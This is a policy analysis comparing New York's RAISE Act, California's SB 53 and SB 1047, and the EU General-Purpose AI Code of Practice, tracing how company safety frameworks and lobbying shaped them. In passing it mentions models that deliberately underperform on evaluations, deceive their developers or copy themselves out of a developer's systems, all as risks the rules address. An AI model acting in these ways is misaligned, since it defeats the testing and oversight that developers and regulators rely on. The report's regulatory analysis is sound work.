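| Who is covered | Developers that trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the amended act |
| Framework duty | Implement and publish a protocol that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm | Publish and comply with a framework on ten topics | Publish and comply with a framework on the same ten topics |
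| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Limit on deployment | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Only what the developer's own framework says | Only what the developer's own framework says |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then up to $30 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
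| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, with incident reports going to the Office of Emergency Services |

### How company practice reached New York

The amended act's eighth finding repeats, almost unchanged, SB 53's finding that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. The finding documents that lawmakers borrowed from developers' existing practice, but New York is not a second, independent case of this. Its legislators took the sentence from California with the rest of the text, and the bill they had written themselves contained no findings.

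The transparency report is the clearest example of how a voluntary practice became law in New York. Developers were already publishing system cards and model cards voluntarily when California made the practice compulsory. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that New York's June bill had no such requirement. New York later copied California's text, which requires a report with each new model and accepts a system card or model card instead.

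New York's June bill already required a document much like a company framework, so a similar requirement might well have become law there without SB 53. The rewrite changed who decides what the document must achieve. Under the June bill, the protections had to be reasonable and reduce the risk appropriately. Under the amended act, as in California, the developer defines its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for not following them. In that respect, the final law is closer to the companies' own policies than the June bill was.

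New York also copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which counts the theft of model weights only if somebody is hurt. The June bill had required a report whenever a theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The change makes New York's 72-hour deadline less of an improvement on California's than it looks. If a thief stole a model's weights in January and used them to hurt people in July, New York would be due a report up to 12 days before California, but both states might learn of the theft about six months late. Lapowsky described the new rule as requiring reports only after harm had occurred, which is right except for SB 53's provision on models that deceive their own developers.

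The amended act leaves out SB 53's whistleblower protections, so New York gives safety staff no specific right to report a breach of the framework and does not require an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### What New York kept or added

New York's main addition is a regulator with its own staff and budget, housed in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers. Large frontier developers pay for the office in proportionate shares. It receives incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from models that companies use internally, and from 2028 it will publish an annual report. Both states require the internal-use summaries every three months unless there is a reasonable alternative, which the developer can choose in California but the office must agree to in New York.

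The office can also make rules "as needed" to implement the act, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. California's Department of Technology can only recommend updates to the statute's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York's wording seems broad enough for the office to ask for reports of stolen model weights even if the theft has not yet hurt anyone. It is much harder to see how the office could bring back the ban on unreasonable risk, because its rules have to implement the act, which contains no such limit.

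The act also has a new registration requirement, under which a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and significant owners, meaning anyone who holds 5% or more of a private company or 50% or more of a publicly traded one. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The act gives the office no power to refuse a company whose safety plans it finds weak, so the requirement is not a licence.

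The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, became deputy director for the RAISE Act in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. By November the state had opened a registration portal and the department had issued guidance with quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries, the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

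Hochul also opened a research centre at Binghamton University that month. It will test AI systems and help DIGIT review company frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes as a weakness that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. In September Hochul had said the state might go further and require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting down a model (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

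### Whether the second law was redundant

Lapowsky argues that copying SB 53 is largely redundant, because the large developers already have to meet its requirements in California. People in New York can also read the frameworks that companies publish for California. Copying a privacy law adds more, because it gives rights to residents who would otherwise have none. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the rewritten bill and vetoing it.

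A developer that complies with California's SB 53 already has nearly everything New York requires it to publish. The June bill would also have covered developers with large computing budgets but revenue below $500 million, which are now exempt from the heavier duties in both states. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), therefore bases its claim that New York goes beyond California mostly on the office, its fees and rules, the faster reporting and the higher fine for repeat violations.

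The larger fine is a weak argument for a second law, since even $3 million is only 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. A second enforcer matters more, because New York's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its own framework even if California's decides not to. The New York act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no such express limit. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this difference may make New York's law more likely to survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that restricts state interference with trade between states. If a court struck down SB 53 on that ground, the copied duties could remain in force in New York. A federal law that displaced state AI rules could remove both.

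The rulemaking office is the best reason to think the act matters, but most of its value depends on what it does next. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* observes that the Department of Financial Services has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York could share its confidential reports with other states through a platform financial regulators already use. But DIGIT had its first full-time employee only about three months before the act was to take effect, and its known guidance so far deals with deadlines rather than new duties. If the office never uses its rulemaking power to require more than California does, Lapowsky's judgement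 will have been mostly right.

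## How the EU Code of Practice drew on company frameworks

New York took its final text from California, but the European rules developed separately, starting from a short list of duties in the AI Act. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. They must evaluate each model by standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't mention safety frameworks, capability thresholds or system cards. The closest the Act comes is recital 114, in its explanatory preamble, which gives "risk-management policies" as one example of what a provider could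 put in place.

Article 56 provides for a code of practice to turn these duties into working rules, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a briefing from a Washington think tank. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). However, following the Code is not conclusive proof that a provider has obeyed the Act.

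*From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief by Soder and Prović (2025) for the think tank interface, explains why the EU needed a Code of Practice. The AI Act is deliberately broad so that it will not become outdated, and the European bodies that would normally supply the detail can take years to write a technical standard. Soder and Prović expect most providers to use the Code because those that choose another route may face closer scrutiny.

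The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to between five and 15 providers. Soder and Prović counted about 33 models above the threshold in July 2025. If the Commission keeps this threshold, commitments designed for a few rich companies will apply to many smaller ones, although the Code lets small firms comply in simpler ways.

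### Who wrote the Code

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and required them to have no financial interests in the matter. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Two of the 13 also link the Code to California. Rishi Bommasani, first author of the California Report, was a vice-chair for transparency and copyright, and Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote the Carnegie paper defending SB 53, was a vice-chair for risk assessment. They could easily have carried ideas between the two projects, though no evidence ties a particular clause to either of them.

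Work began with a meeting on 30 September 2024. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and took written comments on each. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions and the first draft another 354. The Code came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

Model providers had better access than most participants. The chairs held a workshop for them on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and later held more. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announces dedicated workshops for providers and member states, but mentions only plans by the chairs for similar sessions with civil society and downstream industry. Developers could therefore explain their existing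 practices directly to the drafters and object to requirements that went beyond them.

### Traces of company practice in the drafts

The evidence of borrowing is richer for the EU than for the US, because the Code's chairs explained many of their choices along the way. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) ends with a list of what they had drawn on. The chairs write that the most important source was the Act itself. The others include a preliminary review of "existing best practices", responses from the provider workshop, and international approaches such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul.

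The Code's borrowing from the Seoul commitments is documented. The Code also borrowed indirectly from the companies, since the Seoul commitments had much the same outline as the three company frameworks that already existed. The chairs may have had a legal reason to cite Seoul rather than Anthropic or OpenAI, because under Article 56 the drafters have to take account of international approaches, and a company's policy is not one. Some of the wording also points to Seoul, where companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The Code's first draft would similarly require a tier at which risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards".

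The chairs were more direct about system cards. They proposed that companies publish their safety reports, and asked how burdensome this would be "given the common practice of publishing model and system cards". They plainly had these cards in mind when they designed the reporting duty, as California's drafters did.

The most telling resemblance to company frameworks is in how often developers should collect evidence during training. The first draft suggests regular milestones, for example "every four-fold increase in effective compute", which matches both the interval and the unusual unit in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) changed the example to every two- to fourfold increase, a range from OpenAI's interval to Anthropic's. The chairs credit nobody for these figures, and METR and others used the same vocabulary,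 but the chairs very likely consulted the companies' policies when choosing them. The final text has no figure and lets each signatory choose and justify its own trigger points.

The chairs also acknowledged industry more openly in the December draft. In November they had credited the literature, international approaches, earlier EU codes and the expertise of the working groups, and in December they added "industry best practice" and the experience of providers. Company practice also affected which risks made the compulsory list, because the chairs considered, among other things, whether existing work, including work by some providers, had shown that a risk could be assessed.

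The December draft went furthest in a measure on improving frameworks, which would have required signatories to keep their framework at the state of the art, "taking into account other Frameworks or similar policies that are publicly available". Under that wording, a company would have had to read its rivals' policies and consider whether its own fell short.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) leaves out that phrase but keeps the idea in its definitions. A signatory's framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. If most leading developers adopt a new safeguard, a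 signatory that ignores it will find it harder to call its framework state-of-the-art.

SB 1047 would have let courts make a similar comparison, but SB 53 dropped that provision. The European standard depends partly on what providers accept, so it could also fall if the leading providers all relaxed their practices together.

The final chapter does not mention Seoul or any company's framework, so its text alone does not document any borrowing from them. The chairs and vice-chairs do not mention them either in their closing statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), although they call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

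The EU Code of Practice mirrors the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Soder and Prović write. They say it adds specificity, "such as pre-defining risk thresholds", but both companies had defined thresholds in 2023. The Code mostly adds a fixed list of risks, more documentation, and review of that documentation by a regulator.

### The commitments beside company practice

The safety chapter contains ten commitments, down from 19 in the second draft and 16 in the third, partly because the drafters merged some. The table compares the chapter's main parts with the frameworks and promises that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by May 2024. Work on the Code had not yet begun, so the companies could not have been responding to it.

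| Part of the Code | Company precedent by May 2024 | What went beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Clear. All three companies had one | A review at least every 12 months of whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it |
| Risk identification | Clear for the four compulsory risks. OpenAI also promised to look for unknown catastrophic risks | A search that extends to other kinds of harm, including risks to fundamental rights |
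| Risk tiers and acceptance | Clear. All three used capability thresholds | Estimates of when the company will reach the next tier |
| Evaluations | Clear for testing at intervals | Standards of scientific rigour and qualifications for testers |
| External evaluators | Partial. OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations | Outside testing as the default before release |
| Security | Partial. Anthropic set a standard for ASL-3 models | A minimum attacker to defend against, with specific controls |
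| Model reports | Clear in form. Anthropic had promised model cards | A full justification for release, sent to a regulator |
| Responsibility inside the company | Clear at Anthropic and OpenAI | Detailed roles for the board, executives and operational teams |
| Incident reporting | Weak. Anthropic promised to share information with other labs | Reports to a regulator within two to 15 days |

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's 2023 categories were nearly the same: CBRN, model autonomy, cybersecurity and persuasion. The Code's first draft was less similar, with six risks that included automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The second draft made automated research part of loss of human oversight. Discrimination was off the compulsory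 list by the final version, but it remains among the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for further risks.

The Code's list of risks resembles OpenAI's, but the drafters had other sources. They considered whether bodies such as the G7, the UN and the OECD recognised a risk, and most of these risks appear in any international document on the subject. OpenAI had promised to keep looking for kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified, but the Code requires a search that extends well beyond catastrophes. Anthropic deliberately kept bias and privacy out of its RSP, whereas the Code's signatories must consider non-discrimination, privacy, economic security, concentration of power and non-human welfare before deciding which count as systemic.

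#### Deciding whether to proceed

For each of the four risks, a signatory defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. Anthropic set its margin at a sixfold gap in effective compute, while the Code calls only for an "appropriate" one.

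A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and must restrict or withdraw the model where necessary. These rules closely resemble the pause commitment in Anthropic's first RSP and the limits in OpenAI's framework. Anthropic removed the pause from its RSP in February 2026, but as a signatory of the Code it remained committed in Europe not to proceed with a model whose risks it had itself found unacceptable. However, Anthropic writes its own test for "unacceptable", because the Code does not set a threshold.

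#### Evaluations and outside evaluators

The drafters' evaluation requirements went well beyond what the companies had promised. Tests must be reproducible and valid outside the laboratory. Testers must try to bring out a model's full abilities, using techniques at least as good as those of the people likely to misuse it, and must guard against models that deliberately underperform. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing 20 business days for most evaluations. The companies had accepted some of this in principle, since Anthropic and OpenAI planned to test fine-tuned versions of their models.

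The European Commission's second draft was stricter than the final chapter and set numerical targets for signatories. One target was for a company to spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's abilities, in tests for the highest risk tiers, as it spent on its largest project outside safety. No early company framework had a similar requirement, and the final chapter has no such targets.

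In the first draft, the chairs called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release and asked how to allow for an immature evaluation industry. The final code makes outside testing the default, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip it if the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment, or if the signatory searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The first exception is generous in one respect, because any model that was on the market before the chapter came out can serve as the safe comparison, as long as nobody has good reason to think it dangerous. The code also requires that evaluators have no financial dependence on the company. SB 53, by comparison, lets a developer report that no outside evaluator took part.

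The Code also contains something close to the legal protection for independent researchers that the California Report recommended and SB 53 left out. After releasing a model, a signatory must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to its written reasoning if it has any, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators for testing in good faith or publishing what they find, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. No 2023 framework went this far. The signatory chooses the evaluators but must publish its criteria.

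#### Security

The Code sets a minimum security standard comparable to Anthropic's for ASL-3 models, but describes the attacker more precisely. Signatories must defend against insiders and, at a minimum, against a group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Under the Code's glossary, an insider can be an AI model trying to copy itself out of the developer's systems.

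An appendix lists controls, including a register of every device that holds the model's weights, strong encryption, background checks, and a review of access rights at least every six months. A company may substitute other controls that achieve the same objectives, and a model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download. Some of these controls probably came from a report on securing model weights by the research organisation RAND, which Samwald and colleagues name as relevant guidance, rather than from any one company's policy.

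#### Reports to the AI Office and the public

The Code's Model Report covers similar subjects to a system card but is written mainly for the AI Office. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that argument would fail. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the office can interpret the results. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

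The first draft of the Code required companies to send the AI Office the same report they had used for their own decisions. The drafters recorded that some respondents called this onerous and warned that legal departments might start demanding approval before staff could research a risk. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked companies for their reasoning instead. The objection was plausible, but the change means that the AI Office may read an account written for it rather than the one the company used.

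The drafters also scaled back public disclosure. In November 2024 the chairs wanted companies to publish redacted versions of their frameworks and reports. Under the final Code, companies have to publish only summaries, and then only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. That is less than SB 53 requires and less than leading companies were already publishing voluntarily, although the AI Office receives far more than the public ever did.

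The Code protects whistleblowers less than California's law does. The second draft had a separate commitment to protect them, but the final text mentions informing staff of the protection policy and not retaliating against them only as examples of a "healthy risk culture". The drafters otherwise rely on the EU's whistleblower directive. Soder and Prović note that the directive probably would not protect employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers' safety staff are likely to work. In their closing statement, the chairs asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

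#### Incidents

The duty to report serious incidents comes from Article 55 of the Act, not from the companies. A signatory has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. All but the cybersecurity deadline have a counterpart in Article 73, which covers AI systems classed as high-risk. It sets a general limit of 15 days, with two for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

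The Code's breach category expressly includes the theft of model weights and also covers a model copying itself outside the developer's systems. A developer that signed the Code and also falls under SB 53 might have to report stolen weights to EU regulators within five days, but not to California until the theft had led to an injury.

### How much of the Code companies were already doing

The broadest attempt to measure the overlap is Stelling, Yang and colleagues' *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative released the day after the final Code. They worked from the third draft, which had 16 safety and security commitments. For each measure, they looked for relevant passages in the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google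 DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most measures.

That result makes it hard to argue that the draft as a whole was foreign to the industry, but five companies out of more than a dozen can be a minority. A quotation can also be relevant to a measure even if the company promises less than the measure requires. For example, a company that describes some outside testing has a passage on external evaluation, but it has not agreed to make outside testing the default. The researchers caution that their report does not indicate legal compliance and takes no position on what the Code or the companies should do. They compared documents, so the study can't show whether the companies kept their promises.

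The study also cannot show where the measures came from. Matching quotations show only that the texts are similar, and the Code could have influenced the frameworks instead. Most companies wrote their frameworks after the Seoul summit, and some may have consulted the first draft of the Code. Dating each quotation and excluding those later than November 2024 would make the comparison a better test of whether the Code borrowed from the frameworks.

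The final chapter also differs from the draft that the researchers used, so their result does not carry over directly.

### From the Code back to company frameworks

The Code's influence on the frameworks is easier to document in one case. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document for an imaginary developer. METR based an early version on the third draft of the Code and revised it in August 2025 to follow the final chapter. The document lists METR's comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as a secondary source. It therefore combines the Code's rules, which drew on company practice, with material from the companies' own policies.

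In the November 2025 version, METR labels passages by origin. Some come from the Code or the AI Act, some from SB 53, and the rest from neither, including best practices that METR added because the Code requires a state-of-the-art framework. METR also added a section on reporting risks from internal use, which SB 53 requires. A developer could in principle use a single document to comply with both the EU and California rules. To support that aim, METR quotes SB 53's clause on "industry-consensus best practices", which suggests that a company might cite the Code in California as evidence of that consensus.

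The template also shows how much the Code leaves open. The Code requires risk tiers but prescribes none, so METR had to write its own. In the August version, a model reaches one cyber offence tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the imaginary company would need security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company would have to verify the identity of customers who wanted its advanced hacking abilities. The November version calls for testing during training at every doubling of effective compute, which was OpenAI's interval in 2023.

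METR does not recommend simply adopting the template, which it warns may not fully comply with either regime. It also says it does not consider the template state-of-the-art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the clearest example of a company document written to fit the law, but Anthropic names SB 53 as that law, so the framework is better evidence of California's influence than of the Code's. METR's influence will be harder to trace because METR released its template into the public domain, and developers can copy passages from it without saying so.

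## What the leading developers lobbied for

The companies asked for changes while lawmakers and officials were writing these texts, and many of the amendments match their requests. A match alone is weak evidence of the companies' influence, because legislators often hear the same request from several groups and may have wanted the change anyway. A statement from someone who wrote the text about whose concern an amendment was meant to meet is better evidence. Such statements exist for some of the California amendments, but there are hardly any for New York or the EU.

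### Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee, offering to support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. The company approved of the duty to write a safety and security protocol, which it called the bill's "safety core", but wanted most of the rest of the bill removed or narrowed. It noted that such a protocol resembled its own RSP and the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had applied the RSP to two product launches and found the burden reasonable.

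Anthropic argued that the field was too new for the state to prescribe safety measures. Its leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, and the first model launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic warned that a new agency that had never built a frontier model could easily prescribe the wrong thing. It wanted the state to require each company to publish a safety protocol but let the company decide what the protocol contained. Under its proposal, the state could act before harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

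In exchange, Anthropic proposed that after a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its substandard safety protocol had materially contributed, even if a terrorist had carried out the attack. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a buyer from using the laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help.

Under the proposal, the state could have done little about a plainly inadequate protocol until danger was imminent. Liability also deters a company only if it expects to lose in court and still have money to pay damages, and the damages from a mass-casualty event might exceed what it owns.

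Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. He dropped the perjury penalty and the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The amended bill also required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause harm, and it exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quotes Wiener as saying he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry".

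That is the best evidence in any of the three jurisdictions that a company's lobbying changed a text, because it comes from the bill's author. But Wiener also credits "many others" and doesn't say whose requests led to which amendments. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, complained that the changes appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

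Six days later Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It also warned that disclosure alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval, so the law needed stronger incentives as well. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill.

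### The other developers and SB 1047

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter sent to Wiener on the same day as Anthropic's. It supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely, but argued that the risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It also argued that states would weaken both themselves and those agencies by competing for scarce specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. OpenAI was willing to let states regulate issues such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. It did not propose amendments to the safety protocol because it objected to California having such a law at all. Anthropic also thought federal regulation might be best in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

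Google and Meta both wrote to lawmakers opposing the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". Meta's state policy manager told the Los Angeles Times that the company was especially worried about the bill's effect on open-source models, such as its own Llama, which anybody can download and build on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, saying its requirements were premature and duplicated federal work.

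xAI was the exception. Its owner, Elon Musk, called his decision to back the bill a "tough call", and its head of legal signed a letter of support from AI company employees, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). xAI had not yet published a safety framework, so it was supporting a law that would have required something it did not have.

Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI and the Chamber wanted, but he did not share OpenAI's view that the federal government should make such rules.

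SB 53 came much closer than SB 1047 to Anthropic's July 2024 requests.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides what its protocol contains | The company writes it, but it must satisfy a duty of reasonable care | The company writes it, covering ten topics |
| No Frontier Model Division | Removed, with some powers moved to another agency | No such agency |
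| Less exacting records of tests | Records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Summaries of results |
| 15 days to report incidents, instead of 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower rules for employees, not contractors | Covers contractors and some advisers | Covers only employees with certain safety duties |
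| Liability if a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe | A court could weigh the protocol's quality | No new liability for harm |

By the end of 2025 Anthropic had nearly every limit on state power it had asked for, without the liability it had offered to accept in return. Its letter did not necessarily cause this. After the veto, Wiener had to write a bill Newsom would sign, and the governor's expert group had recommended disclosure. The 15-day reporting deadline may reflect the letter's influence, but the EU's AI Act already set the same general limit for serious incidents.

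### Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. It argued that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that mandatory disclosure would create a level playing field. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a few days later, likewise states that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

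Anthropic said the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. It also said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

The last two requests are in tension with Anthropic's 2024 letter, in which it asked the legislature to expect less detail about tests and to scrap the agency that would have set standards. Anthropic could reply that its view of timing had not changed, because it told Newsom in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. But it named the gaps in the last week of the session, while urging the legislature to pass the bill as it stood, so it risked little by naming them. It did not list audits or liability as gaps, although it had written a year earlier that disclosure would not be enough.

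### Who asked for the late cuts

The legislature was still cutting back SB 53 in the two weeks before Anthropic endorsed it. On 27 August, Wiener said he was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry (Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025)). Two days later the appropriations committee passed the bill without its audit requirement, which would have taken effect in 2030. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that legislators also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Amendments made by 5 September narrowed the whistleblower protections and required developers to report stolen model weights only if somebody was hurt.

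Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic had given "technical assistance", and Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group. When asked who had wanted which edit, Wiener said he could not recall many details, and his office said it was "unable to answer". The Public Press requested the legislature's records and received formal letters to committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

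The best evidence of lobbying concerns whistleblower protections. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing trade secrets. His account is credible because he had direct knowledge of the negotiations and some sympathy for the companies' concern. It shows that companies asked for narrower protections and that the law then became narrower. Gandhi didn't name the companies, and Wiener has not said he made the change for them.

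At least one late amendment made the law stricter. It lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50, after Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questioned the higher figure in a hearing.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the final version of SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta called the bill a positive step after Newsom signed it. Google took no public position, but that is weak evidence of neutrality, because a trade group can object on its members' behalf. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who had worked on California's AI bills, told the US Senate in 2024 that lobbyists sometimes hid behind industry groups when they asked for last-minute changes.

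### OpenAI's deemed-compliance proposal

While SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI had proposed that Newsom instead adopt a form of deemed compliance, in which meeting one regime's requirements counts as meeting another's. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made the proposal in a letter dated 11 August 2025 (Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The letter mentions no bill by name.

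OpenAI argued that a separate state regime would duplicate or conflict with commitments it had already made. It had said it would sign the EU Code of Practice, which Lehane wrote "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". It had also agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models' national-security capabilities. It also argued that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, since some tests need sensitive information and security expertise.

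Lehane therefore asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the Code, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He argued that inconsistent rules would help Chinese companies, which he said were unlikely to obey state law. He also asked the state to exempt small developers and startups. In a public post the next day, OpenAI (2025) compared the risk to the effect of California's environmental review law, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build.

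Under Lehane's wording, a developer would qualify for the exemption by signing the Code, whether or not it then followed it. A federal agreement alone would also be enough.

The blogger nomadsvagabonds replied in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that what OpenAI called harmonisation was really substitution. Harmonising the rules would mean agreeing on definitions and cutting duplicate paperwork while each government kept its power to enforce. Under OpenAI's proposal, California would give up that power in return for voluntary commitments. The post argues that the Code is a way to show compliance with a European law, so accepting a signature would leave California with fewer means of enforcement than the EU kept. CAISI agreements are narrower still, since they cover particular tests, may have secret results, and could not be enforced by California. No comprehensive federal law existed for California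 to defer to. The blogger granted that a state should not run tests involving classified threats, but pointed out that requiring companies to publish safety plans and report incidents takes no expertise in those threats.

The critics have the stronger argument, though OpenAI had a point about the Code. The Code requires more than SB 53 on outside testing and security, so a developer that followed it would do much of what California wanted. But Californians would see less, because signatories need to publish only summaries. Employees would lose SB 53's protections, and incident reports would go to regulators in Europe. The case for counting a CAISI agreement as compliance is much weaker, because such an agreement need not cover published frameworks, incident reports or whistleblowers.

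SB 53 contains a limited form of deemed compliance. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows it is treated as having met the state's reporting duty. The clause applies only to incident reporting, and following the EU Code does not qualify. It resembles the most defensible part of OpenAI's request, but no drafter has credited OpenAI's letter for the clause.

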